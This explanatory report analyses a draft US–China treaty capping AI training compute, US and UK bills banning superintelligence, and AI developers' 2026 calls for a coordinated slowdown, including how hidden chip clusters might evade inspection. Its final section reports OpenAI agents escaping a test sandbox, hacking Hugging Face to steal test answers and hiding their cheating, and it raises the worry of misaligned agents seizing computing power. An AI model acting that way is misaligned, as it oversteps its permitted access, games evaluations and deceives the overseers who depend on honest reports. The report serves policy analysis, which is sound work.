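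Two years earlier, Andrea Miotti had proposed the same ceiling in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Under that treaty, states would have regulated AI above 10²¹ FLOP and banned it above 10²⁴. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4. Miotti left the creation of an inspection agency to later negotiations. The agency could have lifted the cap once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build and deploy superintelligence safely. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP was about nine times looser in 2025 than in 2023.

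### Finding and watching the chips

To enforce these limits, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in H100-equivalents. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Under Article V, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them, remotely if necessary.

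Training a model on 16 H100s, the most that anyone may keep unmonitored, would take years to reach the main ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. At half of their theoretical speed, the chips perform 16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so they would need about 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years. Scher and colleagues give two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast.

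The chip limit does much less to protect the limit on post-training. The same cluster reaches 10²³ FLOP in 146 days, or in about ten weeks with 8-bit arithmetic. Memory is also an obstacle for the largest models. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, and the top downloadable models fill about 1,000, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper by one of the draft's authors. Training needs additional memory, but smaller models would fit easily.

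A hidden cluster could be much larger. The times below use 16-bit arithmetic at half speed, and the descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 146 days | 4 years | Legal without monitoring |
| 100 | 23 days | 234 days | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
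| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | Large cooling systems, unusual for a building of its size |

The site with 1,000 chips is the most worrying, because it could break the ceiling in just over three weeks and would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated classifier of satellite images that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s draw. It missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better than this one open analysis, but a government that hides a site would make their work harder.

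Sales records help fill the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. One thousandth of those would fill a 1,000-chip site. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

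The draft's deadlines are inconsistent. Article V gives parties 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit. But under the expected schedule in an appendix, parties register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest by the second year. On that schedule, most parties would be in breach for many months even if they hid nothing.

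New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Under Article VI, inspectors follow each AI chip from fabrication to installation, and any factory they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. If the US and China both agree, the Council may also cap yearly production to slow a breakout.

Under Article VII, inspectors could check what the monitored chips are doing by installing cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs to see whether the results match. Running a finished model takes much less bandwidth between chips than training one, so connecting the chips with slow cables would hinder training while letting existing services continue. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

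### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes exactly 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the agreement begins.

| Years into the agreement | Compute for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
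| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 163 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days |

After five years, the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen 243-fold. Anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could then legally train, in six days, a model as capable as one at the agreement's original prohibition threshold. A developer with approval to use the full 10²⁴ FLOP could match what 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twelve times GPT-4's compute, would have achieved at the start. The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to train such models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

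The rate is very uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about tenfold in one direct comparison of models, with individual estimates from twofold to 400-fold, and calls the method quite unreliable. At twofold a year, the same capability would take 3.1 × 10²² FLOP after five years, enough to require monitoring. At tenfold, 16 H100s could reach that capability in about 20 minutes.

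Algorithms may also not improve at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single change, the switch to the transformer design that today's language models use. A fixed ceiling might therefore work for years and then fail suddenly. The study also finds that algorithms have improved much less for very small training runs, perhaps 20-fold over a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP. But the draft's lowest limit is a million times higher, so this finding does little to reduce the concern.

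Article VIII would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover research on training across scattered sites, better AI chips and better ways to make those chips. The technical body would classify this research as either controlled, and monitor it, or prohibited, in which case nobody could fund, publish or teach it. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

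### Checking the research limits

Research is harder to detect than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. The draft leaves twice that amount unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret team trying to reach the frontier would also need a bigger cluster to test them.

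Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with the limits or make them easier to keep. For finding secret projects, he trusts whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work most. The draft offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, and Scher suggests adding rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. His list also includes interviews, international search warrants, sting operations and polygraph tests, though he concedes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening.

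Companies such as OpenAI, which inspectors would already know about, could face closer checks. AI tools could read all their code and alert a human inspector only to signs of prohibited work, which would protect trade secrets. Companies could also host resident auditors and register research plans in advance. Inspectors could review every training run on the large monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a new method on a few hidden chips, but it could not then use that method on the monitored clusters, where most of the world's computing power would be.

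The checks do not have to catch everyone. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If algorithms then improved at a tenth of their usual pace, five years would bring half a year's normal progress, or a 1.7-fold gain instead of a 243-fold one. He calls the guess speculative, and the result depends on governments prosecuting people who break the law.

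The agreement also depends on human researchers remaining scarce. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. If AI systems do the research instead, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model, and fewer people could report it. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem.

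### Inspections, disputes and military force

Under Article X, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council calling for an inspection, up to 20 times a year. But the Council must agree unanimously, so the United States and China could each refuse an inspection on their own territory. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, gives states no right of refusal. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the treaty on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also avoids this problem by having a 15-seat council approve inspections by majority vote.

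In a dispute, Article XI gives the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. The Council can't find the United States or China in violation without that country's consent, so only other countries can be penalized against their will.

Under the draft, the two powers can still spy on each other and threaten force. Each runs its own verification effort, receives everything the technical body learns and promises not to interfere with the other's satellites. Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions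 or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must state publicly what would end the action and may not seek territory or regime change.

A state can take these actions on its own judgement, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. Other parties agree not to treat them as aggression or to retaliate. It is hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear powers, keeping that promise after the other had bombed one of its data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would use force against a superintelligence project anyway, and that clear rules reduce the chance of misunderstanding. That may be right when the target is a small state outside the agreement. Between the United States and China, a rule that neither may block inspections would probably do more to prevent a war.

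### Non-parties and withdrawal

Countries outside the agreement would struggle to get AI hardware. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and could sell them other advanced chips only if the technical body authorised it. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could stop this too. A country that joined would regain access to chips but would not get a vote on the Council, which decides whether to admit further members. Parties would also have to help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop non-parties from building superintelligence, and Protective Actions would apply to non-parties as well.

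Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

The agreement has no end date, but under Article XV a party may leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, and after leaving it can still face Protective Actions. These terms would prevent a country from building up hardware under the agreement and then leaving to race ahead on AI. But a government leaving because it no longer trusted the others would have little reason to give up its hardware first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, including switches that would let each power permanently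 shut down the other's data centres, but leave them out of the draft.

### How the restrictions would end

The treaty text contains no lifting conditions. The accompanying paper suggests some, and says that the details remain open to debate:

- researchers have a record, over several years, of successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend);
- there is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
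- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a cautious, globally monitored project exists to carry out the development.

Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. The second item on the list requires scientific consensus, though the paper does not specify whose consensus counts. No item on the list resembles the statement's requirement of public support.

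Meeting all four conditions would not legally end the restrictions. That would take an amendment, which requires the Council's consensus, and either China or the United States can veto a higher training limit. If only one of them were satisfied that superintelligence was safe, the restrictions would continue for everyone. The default rule therefore favours caution, as long as nobody leaves or cheats. A power that was behind could also use its veto to hold back a rival, whatever the evidence on safety.

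But if the two powers agree, no other country can stop them. An amendment takes effect for all parties as soon as the Council adopts it, and the others can only comment at the review conferences held every three years. The version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires every party to accept an amendment, so one small state could keep the prohibition in place even if all the others wanted to end it. A simple majority of its council could still raise the training limits.

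The veto also makes it harder to tighten the rules. A fixed ceiling becomes looser each year as algorithms improve, so a country that wanted looser limits would only have to block each reduction. The Director-General's emergency powers would delay the loosening by 30 days.

Judging by Gan's model, time may run out before the conditions hold. In the model, cooperation stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, and safety research by both sides that each can verify delays this only to month 25.5. Scher and colleagues want a track record of several years and think the halt could last decades.

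### A staged route

Since no government is ready to sign the full agreement, an appendix describes how the two countries might reach it in stages. They would begin by tracking chips and issuing a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate the limits while testing verification methods on each other's chips. The ban would take effect only in the fourth stage. The fifth and sixth stages cover solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

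Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and it conflicts with their own case against waiting. Barnett classes algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, and the early stages would slow neither. But those stages would build the tracking and inspection methods that the US and China would need before either would trust a ban.

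### Costs and the risk of authoritarian misuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the agreement's main drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They add that governments could abuse the powers it gives them over data centres, training runs and researchers.

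They reply that the current race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, because a company that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might leave the most powerful technology in history in the hands of one to ten people. They point out that governments already run extensive surveillance, inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research. They also propose to define any new powers narrowly.

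This reply's comparison is fair if superintelligence would arrive within a few years without a treaty. If it is many decades away, people would live under the new surveillance all that time in return for protection against a remote danger. Some of the powers are also unusually broad. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member country, and the list of prohibited topics could grow. Scher acknowledges that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use such checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The draft lets the researcher's home state watch over interviews, which offers little protection when that state is the one abusing its power.

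### Whether limits set in 2025 still work

The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would ban frontier training by a wider margin than ever. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the ceiling, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The safety margin has shrunk since August 2025, when the ceiling was a third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute. If training efficiency triples each year, the margin was gone by August 2026, and by December a developer could legally train a model as capable as one that needed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, that figure is about 2 × 10²⁵. Nobody has shown that models of either size are dangerous, but an agreement signed today would probably need a lower ceiling to provide the protection originally intended.

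The draft also lets people run any model that already exists, which is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable because the models of August 2025 did not seem clearly able to do much to advance superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic make that harder to assume now. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. In August 2026 he still thought that existing systems did not meet this standard.

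If they no longer do, limits on training are not enough. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and nobody knows how to prove that its owner has deleted every copy. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use AI as well as what they train, including on small clusters that the draft leaves alone. Scher considers letting chips run only approved models, but the methods for keeping an approved model from doing prohibited research are not yet robust.

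## Bills in the US and UK that seek an international ban

US and UK legislators introduced three bills in 2026 that would restrict advanced AI at home and press other countries to act. None of the bills makes scientific consensus or broad support a condition for lifting the restrictions. One quotes the 2025 superintelligence statement, including its conditions, but only in the findings that explain why Congress should act.

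| Bill | Restriction | What would end it | Pressure on other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (US, March) | No building or upgrading of AI data centres | New laws on safety, workers and the environment, with a clause that ends the moratorium | No American AI hardware for countries without comparable laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US, September) | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Repeal | Duty to pursue international agreements, plus export controls |
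| Same bill | Pause on advanced AI | A new department has its staff and its rules | Same |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, September) | Ban on superintelligence and on automating AI research | Repeal | Duty to seek a worldwide ban |

Only the pause could end without a vote in the legislature.

### The data centre moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on 25 March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as his partner in the House. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, they wanted to allow time for national AI rules. The bill's findings cite the superintelligence statement, as well as Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who both said in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if others did too. The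 binding sections contain no such condition, so the moratorium would start on the day of enactment, whatever other countries did.

A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if its peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and its design allows for either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts per server rack. Twenty megawatts would power roughly 20,000 H100 chips. Adjoining sites under common control count as one, so a company could not avoid the definition by splitting a campus into small buildings.

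The moratorium would not limit training. Existing data centres could keep running, and 20,000 H100s working at half speed could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft US–China agreement in little more than a day. The bill would stop American computing power from growing, but better algorithms would keep making each chip more useful.

Under the bill, the moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that require the federal government to approve AI products as safe before release, ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, and give communities the power to reject a data centre. One of these laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium is over, so Congress could meet every other condition and still leave it in force. Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these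 conditions, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

The approval of AI products comes closest to the statement's first condition, but officials would approve each product after the moratorium, without anyone having to establish a consensus first. The community veto is a form of public consent, but to a data centre rather than to superintelligence. Voters do seem keen to use such powers. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters passed restrictions in about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, but their main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

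The bill relies on an export ban rather than a treaty. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for use in AI data centres or large-scale AI work. The Secretary of Commerce would have to block these exports to every country without laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. A country could keep building data centres and buying American hardware if it approved AI products before release, protected workers and met the other conditions. Probably no country has all the required laws, and the United States would also lack them when the ban took effect. The ban would initially cover allies such as Britain and Japan as well as China.

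Export bans of this sort need no negotiation, and they give other governments a concrete reason to change their laws. But they work only on countries that cannot get the hardware elsewhere. China, which makes some AI chips, would face less pressure than an ally that makes none. Once a country had qualified, the bill would not limit what that country trained with American chips or provide for inspections.

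### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their second bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text. They published and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Both versions are now in committee.

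The definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The introduced text requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Even the revised definition is broader than the usual one, because a slight lead over humans in most domains would be enough. Companies and prosecutors could argue for years over what "most domains" means.

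A further ban covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A strict regulator might find that today's models already meet the deception criterion, since OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating when they escaped from a test in July. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, however, reports that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot but could slow the release of new ones.

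The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. That is half of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took, and ten times the ceiling in the draft US–China agreement. The pause would begin immediately and end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

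In a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders says that the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop the rules. In the sponsors' summary, however, an expert board only advises the department. The pause would end when the rules were ready, even if the board were divided or unanimously opposed. The president's choice of officials would matter more than the board's views. An administration could fill the posts quickly and write lenient rules if it wanted to race, or leave posts empty if it wanted the pause to last.

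Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, in which the government cancels a firm's charter and forces it to dissolve. The department could also order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet.

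The new department would work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence, and the United States would use export controls to the same end. The domestic ban and pause would not depend on those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without a treaty. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a fair argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the possibility that China would use an American pause to catch up.

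The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, opposed the bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he accepts that a pause of some years may be necessary until people know much more about regulation and alignment, but he objects to a permanent, unilateral ban. His position is closer to the superintelligence statement than the bill is, since both he and the statement would let development resume when knowledge improves. Some of the bill's supporters also seem not to insist on a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy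 group that wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

President Trump firmly opposes a ban. The day before the bill's introduction, he told the UN General Assembly that "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. He uses the word for AI in general, however. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has since called for a pause and a permanent ban. But both American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Even if they passed, Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is more than a narrow Democratic majority could provide.

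### The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. According to Parallel Parliament, bills at this stage may consist of little more than a title and a one-sentence summary. The bill before Parliament and ControlAI's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, use the same phrase about prohibiting "development, deployment and operation". Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* also presents the draft's definition of superintelligence as the bill's. For now, the detailed powers and penalties are best read as ControlAI's proposal, which MPs could rewrite.

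The draft defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert, displace or otherwise neutralise the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not use human intelligence as a benchmark, so a system with narrow but overwhelming hacking skills could count. The ban also binds the Crown, so the government could not build such a system for its own military.

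Most of the draft deals with precursors to superintelligence. The first kind is resources, and the Home Secretary would have to list computing power as one of them. Designated suppliers would have to record who gets it, how much and for what purpose, and report suspected offences. The draft sets no limit on training compute.

Four skills count as precursors: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons, in each case without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for example by filtering training data and not rewarding the relevant behaviour during training. A company that deliberately improved one of them could be guilty of facilitating superintelligence, even if it did not want to build it. Making a model more capable in general tends to improve several of these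 skills at once, so these rules could restrict frontier developers nearly as much as a limit on compute.

The draft also outlaws certain research aims, which it calls accelerants. The main one is automated AI research, in which AI systems shape the goals or methods of the work without a person approving each important stage. London-based Google DeepMind would need to keep people in charge of that work or move it abroad.

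People who developed superintelligence or intentionally automated AI research could face life imprisonment. Companies could face penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would order the models destroyed. The draft still needs some correction, because the fine for ignoring the required precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

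The draft has no expiry clause and no condition for lifting the ban. The Home Secretary must reassess the precautions every six months and use the best scientific evidence when setting them, but these reviews cannot end the ban. Evidence that a superintelligence was safe would do little to help a defendant, because the draft defines superintelligence by its capabilities. A perfectly obedient system that could defeat the army would still be illegal. The draft also rules out good intentions and voluntary safety codes as defences to deliberate development.

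### The duty to seek a treaty, and the government's response

Part 5 of the draft would require the Home Secretary to "seek to secure" a worldwide ban with verification, enforcement and ways to induce other states to join. The minister would have to convene or co-convene at least one ministerial meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on the negotiations. The first report would set out the government's aims and the forums in which it might pursue them. These duties would make it clear if a government did nothing, but they could not guarantee a ban.

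The list of what the treaty should contain leaves out how the treaty would end. It also names only one group of countries that Britain must talk to, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The minister would decide whether to hold talks with China, although a worldwide ban would hardly work without it.

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. It said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026,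 *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). More than 125 parliamentarians, including Sobel, support ControlAI's weaker demand for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

Backbench bills rarely become law without government support. Ahead of the second reading, due on 13 November, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further. On 30 November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham took up part of what the letter had asked for by proposing a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 summit in November 2027. Its four guardrails are human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. Burnham described AI that builds itself without human control as a dangerous tipping point, but none of the guardrails prohibits it. The ControlAI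 draft, by contrast, would make working towards such AI a crime.

### What a national law can do about development abroad

A national law mainly binds people and companies within that country's jurisdiction. Under ControlAI's draft, an offence occurs only if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. A London team that trained a model on rented American servers could break the law, but a company that did all the work in Texas would not. If Britain acted alone, some of the research would probably move abroad.

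An American ban would matter far more than a British one, because the leading companies are American and the United States can restrict exports of hardware that other countries want. But the United States still could not send inspectors into a Chinese data centre without China's consent. For this reason, Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the United States must combine any ban with international agreements and measures to deter other countries.

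Acting first helps in an assurance game, where a law that threatens American executives with prison would be good evidence that the US intends to restrict AI, but in a prisoner's dilemma the same law would give China time to catch up. A bill could reduce that risk by taking effect only once other named countries had passed similar laws, which is roughly what Hassabis and Amodei said they would accept. None of the three bills makes its domestic restrictions conditional in this way.

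The permanent bans could also outlast the treaty they are meant to bring about. The United States and Britain might ban superintelligence by law and then join a treaty that ends once scientists reach a consensus on safety. When the treaty ended, developers in other countries could build superintelligence, but those in the United States and Britain would have to wait until their legislatures repealed the bans.

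## Calls by AI developers for a coordinated slowdown, and the US–China talks

The bills would restrict AI at home first and then seek agreement abroad. In 2026, several leading AI developers instead proposed letting development continue while governments and companies built the means to slow down together. They would use those means if AI began to improve faster than people could control it.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for such a mechanism, according to Axios. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how far AI has taken over building AI. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled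 researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Claude did less well at deciding what to do next. At 129 moments Anthropic picked because a researcher had made a poor choice, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic therefore does not think it has reached full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor, but it warns that this could come sooner than most institutions expect.

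Anthropic wants the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expects that it would slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic adds that a credible pause must have rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it does not propose any.

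### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

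A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asks the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures the day after publication (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and the programmer Simon Willison gives a later figure of 1,324.

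Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Most employees did not sign. In an early count quoted by thezvi, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

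Dean Ball, who criticized the 2025 superintelligence statement, now works at OpenAI and signed this one. He does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary, but he thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for it. The signatories agree that there should be a way to slow AI development, but they disagree about when to use it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another signatory at OpenAI promised to fight any permanent pause.

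In September Amodei called for the companies to start slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which showed him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

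His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step whatever others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so governments would have to help.
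- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. Such a slowdown partly avoids Ball's objection to a prohibition, because researchers would keep working with frontier models while they looked for ways to control them.

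Altman said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the essay too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little about Amodei's first concern, that AI speeds up AI research inside the companies, because a company can use an unreleased model for that research.

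### Conditions for slowing down and conditions for resuming

| Proposal | What it seeks | When the slowdown would start | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition of superintelligence | Now | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Option to slow or pause | When other leading developers verifiably do the same | Not specified |
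| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools to control the pace | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower gains in capability | Now, with wider coordination to follow | No end date, but companies take adequate time on safety and evaluators confirm it |

Anthropic's conditions, reciprocity and verification, determine when a slowdown can begin, while those in the superintelligence statement, scientific consensus and broad support, determine when a prohibition may end. A single agreement could therefore contain all four. But if scientists never agree, superintelligence would remain prohibited under the statement, whereas development would continue under Anthropic's approach if nobody finds a way to verify a pause.

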